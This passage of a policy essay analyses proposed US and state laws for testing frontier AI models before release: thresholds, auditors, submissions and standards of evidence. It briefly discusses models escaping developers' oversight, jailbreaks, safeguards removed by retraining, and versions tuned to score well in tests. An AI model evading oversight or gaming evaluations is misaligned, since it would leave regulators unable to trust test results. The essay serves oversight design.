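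The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a similar weakness. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that has since expired, would have had the Commerce Department recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. At a sixfold yearly gain, the required compute could fall by a factor of 36 during a two-year wait. It would be better to let an agency raise or lower the threshold after public notice and comment, within limits set by Congress.

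### What the training total leaves out

Distillation is the most direct way around a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, many of them written by a much larger model. By the usual formula, this takes 6×10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, yet the small model may have acquired much of the larger model's ability. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators dropped the clause, and CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models built by any other method.

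Developers also keep training a model after the first long run. They fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation for this later training toward the total. But reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of attempts, many of them failures, and the bill does not specify whether the computation used to produce the attempts counts.

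It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's 10²⁶ model, adding only a little training, is a frontier developer. The bill counts the original run together with later changes, but it defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model. The 2024 Senate bill avoided the problem by expressly including anyone who fine-tunes a covered model.

Inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, is not counted in the training compute total. A model can do better with the same weights by reasoning for longer, or by trying several solutions and keeping the best. A customer with a large budget may therefore get results that the developer never saw in its own tests.

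Sara Hooker drew on problems like these in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) to argue that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds as governments currently use them are likely to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended thresholds as a first filter because capability tends to rise with compute, a developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check the estimate to some extent. They did not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs.

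Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that treats every model below the compute threshold as safe. Heim and Koessler's filter still works if few dangerous models fall below the threshold, but distillation and better efficiency will put more of them there every year. Lower thresholds for particular fields could help, though only with dangers that have already been identified. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

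### Capability thresholds

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Secure AI Act) has no compute threshold. It would cover any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This definition would still cover dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, including distilled models.

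The words "could be modified" are useful because a developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with an attack, and someone else may later undo that training. But the bill sets no limit on the amount of modification, and with enough extra training, a skilled team could probably turn almost any large model into a useful hacking tool. A workable version would set a limit, for instance by counting only what a competent team could achieve with 1 percent of the original training compute.

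The definition is also circular. A developer must give the NSA access to a model before release if the model is capable enough to be dangerous, but the developer may have to test the model to find out whether it is. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST to develop technical evaluations for deciding which models meet the definition. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to establish the Board, but the bill sets no deadline for the evaluations and does not postpone the duty to submit models until the evaluations are ready. At first, developers would have to rely on the definition's wording alone to decide whether their models are covered.

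A wrong guess about coverage could cost a developer at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, though the developer would first get seven days to withdraw it and give the NSA access. King & Spalding expects that companies will need to record how they reached each decision on coverage, and warns that the Board's tests could change. Developers could contest the requirement to register a model with NIST, but the bill has no equivalent procedure for contesting the requirement to give the NSA access.

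A capability threshold can also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A company that searches hard will find more of them and have to submit its model, while one that barely looks can claim it had no reason to submit. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring a basic set of tests for every company that might have a dangerous model, and it could use compute to identify those companies.

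### A two-stage trigger

A two-stage trigger uses compute to decide which developers must run a short screening test, and the test results to decide which models need a full review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests a similar design, with a public screen based on compute or capability before classified testing. She compares it to export control, where the government has for decades published technical limits such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods secret.

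American merger law has a similar structure. Companies must notify the government of deals above a dollar threshold that the Federal Trade Commission adjusts each year. Most deals go ahead after a short waiting period, and antitrust agencies demand detailed information about only a few. The agencies can also challenge a deal that was too small to require notification.

Suppose the first threshold for AI models is 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of the 1.8×10²⁵ model would notify the government before training, then run a fixed set of cyber and biological tests on a version that does not refuse requests. If the scores were clearly low, the developer could release the model without further review. High or ambiguous scores would require a full review by the tester. A developer might get low scores by putting little effort into the tests, so the tester should repeat the screening on a random sample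 of models. The standard of evidence determines what a full review must establish.

Because screening is much cheaper than a full review, legislators can set the compute threshold low. Choosing 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ keeps the threshold effective for about two years longer if efficiency triples annually, and about 15 months longer if it rises sixfold. A low threshold also gives developers less reason to stop training just short of it, since crossing it requires only a notice and some tests.

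Some dangerous models will fall below any threshold, so the deciding authority needs a way to require testing for them too. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose substantial catastrophic risk, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them. CSIS calls this slower and more democratic than the EU's power to designate models. It is probably too slow for testing before release, because a developer can finish and release a model before the legislature acts. Congress could instead let the authority designate individual models on published grounds, such as screening scores that match those of a model already under full review. Without such grounds, a designation power would make it easier to impose unexplained restrictions like the one Commerce imposed in June.

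### Revenue, spending and the incumbents

Revenue and spending thresholds are easy to check and keep universities and small companies out of the system, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold makes this problem worse because it also excludes large models made by small companies.

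The FRONTIER Act shows the danger of requiring both revenue and spending. Its licensed auditors would review only "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but not yet sold anything would escape that review. It would also fall outside the lower "large" category, which requires more than $50 million in revenue and whose members must hire an outside compliance auditor every year.

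Joining the tests with "or" avoids this. Anthropic's framework does so, as did a proposal that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent to the administration in May. The proposal would have applied to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million from AI products, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

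Michigan's H.B. 4668 would apply only if a developer spent more than $5 million on computing for the model and more than $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. It would therefore cover an inexpensive model from a large laboratory but not one from a startup that had built nothing else. CSIS thinks the aim was to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, though the work leading up to it apparently cost much more.

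Even a carefully chosen money test does not fully resolve the objection that mandatory testing protects the companies already at the frontier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy blueprint, describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier. Whether these requirements keep startups out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the testing. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers, secure facilities and testing staff over many products. A newcomer may have only one model, and a month's delay could use up a good part of its money.

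Incumbents may also influence the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards can be influenced by whoever knows most about the technology, usually a leading developer. Without proposing anything improper, such a company could recommend the tests it already runs, and its competitors would then have to build the same testing systems from scratch.

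Training above 10²⁶ FLOP already costs so much that the price of testing is unlikely to be the main obstacle to entry. SB 1047 set a minimum training cost of $100 million alongside that threshold. Startups that build products on someone else's model would not normally need a review of their own. A high revenue threshold would even favour newcomers, because they could release models without a review while larger rivals waited for theirs.

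The objection is therefore a good reason to subsidise new entrants but not to exempt them, because a dangerous model from a company without revenue can do as much damage as one from Google. The government could test a company's first covered model for free and charge established developers in proportion to their revenue. Whether a model had to be tested would depend on its compute and capability, not on the developer's finances.

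### What counts as a release

Developers usually release frontier models in stages. A model may go first to outside testers, then to a few trusted partners, then to paying customers. If the testing requirement applies only to the last stage, hundreds of organisations may be using the model before the required tests begin.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest definition of deployment, which is making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June would have been a deployment, because the partners used it for defensive security work. The exception for evaluation is sensible, since outside testers need access before a review can finish. But a company could abuse it by calling a large commercial launch a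 "beta test". A cap on the number of testers and a ban on charging them would make this harder.

Warner's bill is less precise. Its duties apply before a provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model, and the bill never defines that phrase. Selling access to ten banks would presumably qualify, but free access for ten hospitals is less certain, especially as the section's heading refers to "public release". Ball's draft statute instead lists forms of distribution, including downloads under an open-source licence, hosted access through a website or programming interface, and copies that run on a user's own device. The list leaves less room for dispute, but Congress would have to add any new form of distribution.

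Anthropic's framework would require a system card, a public account of a model's tests and risks, when a developer deploys a covered model for "general access". A limited release to partners would not require one. That may be reasonable for a public document, but mandatory testing should apply before a limited release too. Partners can misuse a model or lose control of their accounts, and those with the weakest safeguards may have the most dangerous version. A narrower review could be enough for a limited release, provided the developer returned for a full review before opening access to everyone.

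### Use inside the company

A testing law has to settle whether a developer can use a dangerous model internally before the public can use it. Even without a release, a model that writes code on the company's own network could damage systems, help a dishonest employee or escape the developer's control. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited incidents of models escaping human oversight and called for more examination before deployment "both internally and externally".

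Current proposals cover internal use in much less detail than public release. Warner's bill has no express rule for it. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months, and the report would have to cover models the developer uses internally if they are substantially riskier than its public ones. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and its emergency power also covers development and internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act would require the government to examine a model before employees start using it.

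A rule that covers internal use is hard to draft because internal use has no launch date to trigger the test. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and researchers have to run them to learn how they behave and whether they are safe. If every version had to pass the test before researchers could run it, they couldn't do the testing that the rule requires.

A better trigger is the moment the developer gives the model power to act. Researchers could question and test a new model in an isolated environment without permission, but they would need a review before letting it change the company's main code, use the open internet without supervision or help train other models. To limit the number of reviews, the rule could apply only to models that score higher on the screening tests than any model the tester has already reviewed. Enforcement would still be hard, because the government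 can see a public launch but not a change in an employee's permissions. Developers would have to keep logs, and the statute would have to protect employees who report violations.

### Open weights and updates

Publishing a model's weights deserves its own review, even if the public has used the model through a website for months. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back or monitor their use. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training. The tester therefore needs to examine what the model can do after such training, a check that matters less while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

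Two of the federal bills cover the open release of models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treats an open-source release as a deployment, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Neither approach does much about weights that a foreign laboratory publishes abroad. An American cloud company could offer the model to customers the same day, and hosting a model it did not train would not by itself make the company a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. A separate bill from Gottheimer would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but it would not restrict the private market. Congress could make the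 first American company to offer such a model commercially responsible for submitting it for testing. This would reduce use of an untested model but not prevent it, because people could still download the weights themselves.

Ordinary updates are a more frequent problem because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. A full review of each change would overwhelm the tester and could make users less safe. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks of learning that Commerce objected to a jailbreak, and a compulsory review would have slowed that repair. But testing only the first version would let a developer submit a weak model and improve it the following week.

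The American AI Security Act requires that the NSA have access to a model before its initial release and again before deployment "following substantial modifications", in MeriTalk's words. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial change is partly circular, because a change counts if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Warner's bill does not mention updates, so developers would have to guess when a changed model becomes a new one.

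US drug regulation offers a workable precedent. A manufacturer needs approval before selling a drug with a major change, must notify the regulator of a moderate one, and can report a minor one in its next annual report. For AI models, major changes would include a new training run that raises screening scores, weaker safeguards, and tools that let the model act on other computers. A large increase in the computation allowed for each answer could also count as major. Repairs that only strengthen safeguards could go ahead at once, with notice to the tester.

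The amount of extra training is a poor guide to which changes to a model matter. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore add up to 6×10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model trained with 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, usually without becoming a new provider. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that amount.

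A rule based on test scores works better, provided developers compare each new version with the last one the tester reviewed. Suppose a 10 percent rise in a screening score triggers a new review. Three updates that each add 4 percent raise the score by about 12.5 percent in total, but a developer that compared each update only with the previous version would not have to submit any of them.

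## What the developer must submit and who tests it

A tester can find only what its access allows. A tester with ordinary chat access can ask questions and read the answers, but it can't retrain the model to find out what a thief or a patient attacker could do with it. The developer's servers would also record every question, so the developer could train its next model on the test questions.

A binding submission should therefore contain:

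- the model, in a form that the tester can run and retrain
- a second version that does not refuse dangerous requests
- the developer's own test results, including the unfavourable ones
- the safeguards it plans to use, such as filters, account checks and monitoring
- the deployment plan: who will get the model, with which tools, and how much computation it may spend on an answer

A tester can use the version without refusals to measure what the model can do, and the release version to measure how much of that a user can reach. If the first completes 12 of 20 simulated network break-ins and the second completes one, the safeguards are blocking an ability the model has, so the tester should spend its remaining time trying to get past them. If both versions complete one, the safeguards matter much less. A tester with only the release version would see one completed break-in in either case and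 could not tell the two apart.

Developers usually work with a model for months before the tester gets it for a few weeks, so their results are a good guide to where the tester should look. But the results have to be complete. American drug companies must give the regulator their unfavourable trials as well as their favourable ones. AI developers should likewise have to submit records of failed safeguards and abandoned test runs, and the raw transcripts behind their scores.

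### What the bills require

| | Secure AI Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NSA's AI Security Center | NSA | Licensed private auditor |
| Model | Weights, configuration files, runtimes or software libraries | Access to the model | Access to "systems" on request |
| Developer's test results | No | Yes | On request |
| Deployment plan | No | Yes | On request |
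| Timing | At least 21 days before release | Before release and after substantial modifications | Throughout the audit, with no link to a release |

Warner's Secure AI Act has the most concrete list. Besides the weights, it names the configuration files that describe how the model's parts fit together, the runtimes that execute it, and the software libraries it depends on. These details matter because the weights alone are just a large file of numbers. The list joins its items with "or", so a developer might argue that it need not supply all of them, and changing the word to "and" would be safer.

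The Secure AI Act does not require the developer to submit a version of the model without refusals. The NSA could use the weights to train the refusals away itself, but this takes time, and clumsy retraining can damage the abilities the agency wants to measure. The bill also does not require the developer to submit its own test results or its release plans.

The American AI Security Act covers those last two. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans along with the model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full". The meaning of "full" matters because a developer might claim that an unlimited chat connection qualifies. A good statute would require the files on Warner's list, the information this bill requires, and the version of the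 model without refusals.

Handing over the model's weights creates a risk of theft, which the law's confidentiality rules have to address. Alternatively, the tester could work on the developer's own machines. The law would then have to guarantee the tester's right to retrain the model and ban the developer from reading the test questions.

### Matching the tested version to the released one

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The publicly released version later came 32nd. Only a ranking was at stake, but Volkswagen had done something similar in official emissions tests. The software in its diesel cars recognised the test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted.

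Warner's bill allows the same trick because it does not require a developer to release the same weights it gave the NSA. The developer could submit an early version and keep training until launch day.

The usual technical way to check that the released weights are the ones tested is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. The tester would record the hash of the weights on submission, and the developer would certify at launch that the released weights have the same hash. The certificate should also list the filters, tools and computation limits, because identical weights can be much more dangerous with weaker filters or more tools.

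A strict hash rule would cause a practical problem because developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but barely changes what the model can do. The developer could list its compressed versions in the submission so that the tester can check that they score about the same as the original.

After release, the tester should buy access like any other customer and repeat some of its tests. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the tester would need to compare success rates over many attempts.

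### Penalties for false statements

Certificates are useful only if lying on them is risky. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. That law would cover a submission to CAISI or the NSA, but what protection a private auditor would have is less clear.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not knowingly "convey a false impression" in its public report on a new model, which seems to cover statements that are literally true but misleading. Reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt. The largest developers would also be liable for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report they send to the government after an audit. The penalty for either violation would be up to $1 million a day. But neither clause expressly covers what a developer tells the auditor during the audit, when a lie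 could do the most damage. Congress should extend the penalty to those statements and require developers to correct a submission when the facts change.

### Government testers

The tester does not have to be the authority that decides on a release, so Congress can choose the tester mainly for skill and access. CAISI could get classified information about threats more easily than a private firm could. Sexton worries about speed, though, because developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

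Classified computing facilities and expert staff are bigger costs for CAISI than chips, and AI companies can pay those experts much more. Money for chips is probably not CAISI's main difficulty because, as Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out, running tests takes far less computation than training a model.

Warner's bill would also have the NSA run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, could test their own systems against an unreleased model. A hospital software company, for example, could find and fix weaknesses before criminals could use the same model. This is one of the bill's best ideas, and it would be useful even if the NSA never recommended a change to a model.

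The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the Department of Energy the tester, whose laboratories have long experience with nuclear secrets and very large computers. The Department would arrange blind evaluations and independent third-party assessments where feasible, according to Biometric Update. Outside assessments are a useful check on any government tester, particularly one that keeps its methods secret.

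### How the FRONTIER Act's private auditors would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would license auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, staff qualifications and subcontractors, and explaining how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

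An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be poorly safeguarded. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, which gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

Each very large developer would hire and pay its own IVO. The bill leaves rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It does ban financial ties to the developer and pay that depends on the findings, but only for the separate auditor that checks whether a large developer follows its published safety framework. Congress could easily extend both bans to IVOs.

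IVOs would mainly audit the developer, assessing its safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models it uses internally. They would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that response was enough.

None of this has to happen before a release. A developer could launch a model in January and wait until June for the next scheduled report. The IVO would have to report sooner if it concluded that a new capability had undermined its earlier findings, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. But the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

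If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, an auditor reluctant to upset its client could delay making one. It would be better to start the 72 hours when a test result crosses a threshold set in advance in the IVO's plan.

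The system would also start slowly, because developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client.

### Would private auditors test better than government?

Supporters of IVOs expect them to be faster and more skilled than an agency. Policy Gradients, published by the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites their expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change a statute. Sexton adds that private auditors could shield decisions from White House pressure, though under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would still have the power to stop a model.

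The argument from competition is the weakest of these. Competition improves what buyers care about, and a developer buying an audit may care most about getting a quick and favourable one. Losing a licence is a serious threat, but it may come only after something has gone wrong. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. IVOs would also have more trouble getting classified information than government reviewers would. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

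Khan questions whether private auditors are needed. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to examine. But there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to test their models directly. Building a new industry of AI auditors could take longer, and the auditors would depend on the companies they audit. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, which might justify a mixed system.

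A mixed system seems right, in which the government runs the tests before release and IVOs audit how companies behave between releases. Pre-release tests are few, urgent and partly secret, so they suit a government laboratory. Checking whether a company follows its own procedures takes many hours of interviews and document reviews, and private auditors already do such work in other industries.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

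For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit, employing and managing the staff who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents describing it. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings contributed to crashes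 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit. A 2020 House committee report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit's respondents said they had felt such pressure. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department judged the system more favorably and supported continued delegation.

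The record does not prove that delegation always fails. The FAA's clearest mistake was knowing so little about a new and powerful part of the design. Each frontier model is almost entirely new, so a government could safely leave much less to the developer.

The case also shows how hard it is to punish deception. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. An AI testing law should therefore penalise the company for failing to disclose an important change, even if no one can prove what a particular employee knew.

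Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through their pay and furlough rankings. IVO staff would not work for the developer, but a small audit firm with one or two clients might be almost as reluctant to displease them.

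### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Europe's system for medical devices is closer to the FRONTIER Act. The maker of a high-risk device hires a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated to certify products under EU law. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

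TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never ordered tests of the implants. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A British expert group later found that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

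The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A similar claim against an IVO would almost certainly fail, because the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might be reluctant to audit a frontier developer. But Fathom promises auditors who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under this bill they would be held accountable almost entirely by the threat to their licences. Allowing claims for gross negligence, up to a fixed amount, would be a better compromise.

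In 2012 the European Parliament called for official approval of the riskiest devices before sale. The EU instead kept its notified bodies and tightened the rules for them. The European Commission recommended surprise audits in 2013, and a 2017 regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years. The regulation also requires notified bodies to test samples during those audits, and generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with the same manufacturer.

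The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs much better access to records than TÜV Rheinland used. But like the old European rules, it does not itself require surprise checks or hands-on testing. The Under Secretary could add both when setting the minimum requirements for assessments. A surprise check of an AI company might mean inspecting a live service's settings without notice, or testing the service through an ordinary customer account.

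### Keeping testers independent

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

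Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

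Pooled funding would be fairly easy to add to the FRONTIER Act. The bill already has the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to run their register. A larger fee could go into a fund from which the government pays the IVOs, so that no IVO's income depends on pleasing one client.

Random assignment is harder with so few companies. If three IVOs audit five developers, each will audit the same ones repeatedly. An IVO strong in cybersecurity may also know little about biology. The government could instead choose at random among the IVOs qualified for each job and change the assignments every two or three years. Khan recommends independent selection and rotation for the same reason. An IVO should also not be allowed to sell consulting services to a developer it might audit.

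Cooling-off periods restrict moves between testers and the companies they test. In the US, an audit firm generally has to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief was recently on its audit team. AI testing needs a similar rule for people moving in both directions, but a long ban could leave nobody to hire because, as Khan notes, the necessary expertise barely exists outside the frontier companies. A one-year ban on working on a former employer's models and a duty to sell any shares in AI developers would be more realistic.

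Government bodies need these rules too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would write the evaluations under Warner's bill, would include experts from AI companies. Members could not vote on matters that would "directly and materially benefit" their employers. But a general test affects every developer, so a member could claim that it does not directly benefit any one of them. The Board should hear from company experts without giving them a vote.

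Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested another arrangement in September, in which outside evaluators would have desks, access badges and laptops inside each frontier company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company behaves between releases, which a tester with only a copy of the model cannot. But they would also spend every day among the people they are supposed to judge, as Boeing's unit did. The government should choose and pay them, and move them to another company before they become too comfortable.

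## The standard of evidence

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. A statute that doesn't set a standard for this decision invites another dispute like the one in June, when Anthropic could not tell what evidence would have satisfied the Commerce Department. Congress has to specify what someone must show about a model, how convincing the evidence must be, and who bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in tests of frontier models.

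### Five legal tests

American drug law puts the burden of proving safety on the company. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" for its proposed use, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The company must run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", a phrase that does not go out of date because it names no particular test.

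The better-known phrase, "substantial evidence", is the standard for showing that a drug works. It means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. One such investigation can be enough if other evidence confirms it. Elsewhere in American administrative law, "substantial evidence" is a much lower standard, roughly what a reasonable person might accept as adequate. If an AI bill borrowed the phrase without the drug-law definition, courts would probably apply the lower standard.

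For high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, the U.S. Code requires the FDA to deny approval when there is "a lack of a showing of reasonable assurance" of safety. Under the FDA's *21 CFR § 860.7* (2012), a device meets this test when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks and the evidence demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk. The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence for these devices, including partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports cannot show that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify one whose safety is doubtful. An AI law could treat evidence the same way, so that one credible report of a jailbreak would justify more testing, but a few reassuring anecdotes would never be enough to approve a model.

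Weighing benefits against risks is harder for AI than for medical devices. A patient with a pacemaker gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. With a frontier model, the users benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used it. If Congress wants the deciding authority to count a model's usefulness in its favour, the statute should expressly authorise that. Otherwise, each side will interpret "safe" to suit its own preference.

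Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of dangerous failures. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is one in ten million. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The FAA treats these numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

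California's SB 1047 would have used a looser test. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons such as pathogens, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and anything comparably grave. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which makes sense because withholding a model does little good if a search engine gives the same help.

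SB 1047's sponsors weakened its standard as it moved through the legislature. Originally, a developer seeking an exemption from some duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A later draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, replaced this with "provide reasonable assurance". IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that the standard was lowered again in August 2024, to "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the developer's position, judged partly by the quality of the developer's safety protocol and its investigation of risks.

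These changes moved the focus from the model to the company's conduct. A careful developer could release a dangerous model without breaching a duty of reasonable care if nobody could reasonably have found the danger. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi took the final version to mean that no one ever has to "prove" anything. That is fair about the release itself, since no official would have reviewed the evidence beforehand. But developers would still have had to assess each model and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The state's attorney general could then have used those records in court, where the state would normally have had the burden of proof.

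Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest standard of evidence for the government. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above the bill's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

"Imminent" is the most troublesome word in that test. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen may need months to grow it, so the harm could be foreseeable long before it was imminent. The reported terms also do not set a minimum probability. In ordinary English, a 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as a risk of more than 50 deaths, but a judge deciding whether to halt a valuable product might expect the harm to be closer to likely. The bill could state a minimum probability, or direct the judge to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

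### How one inconclusive result comes out

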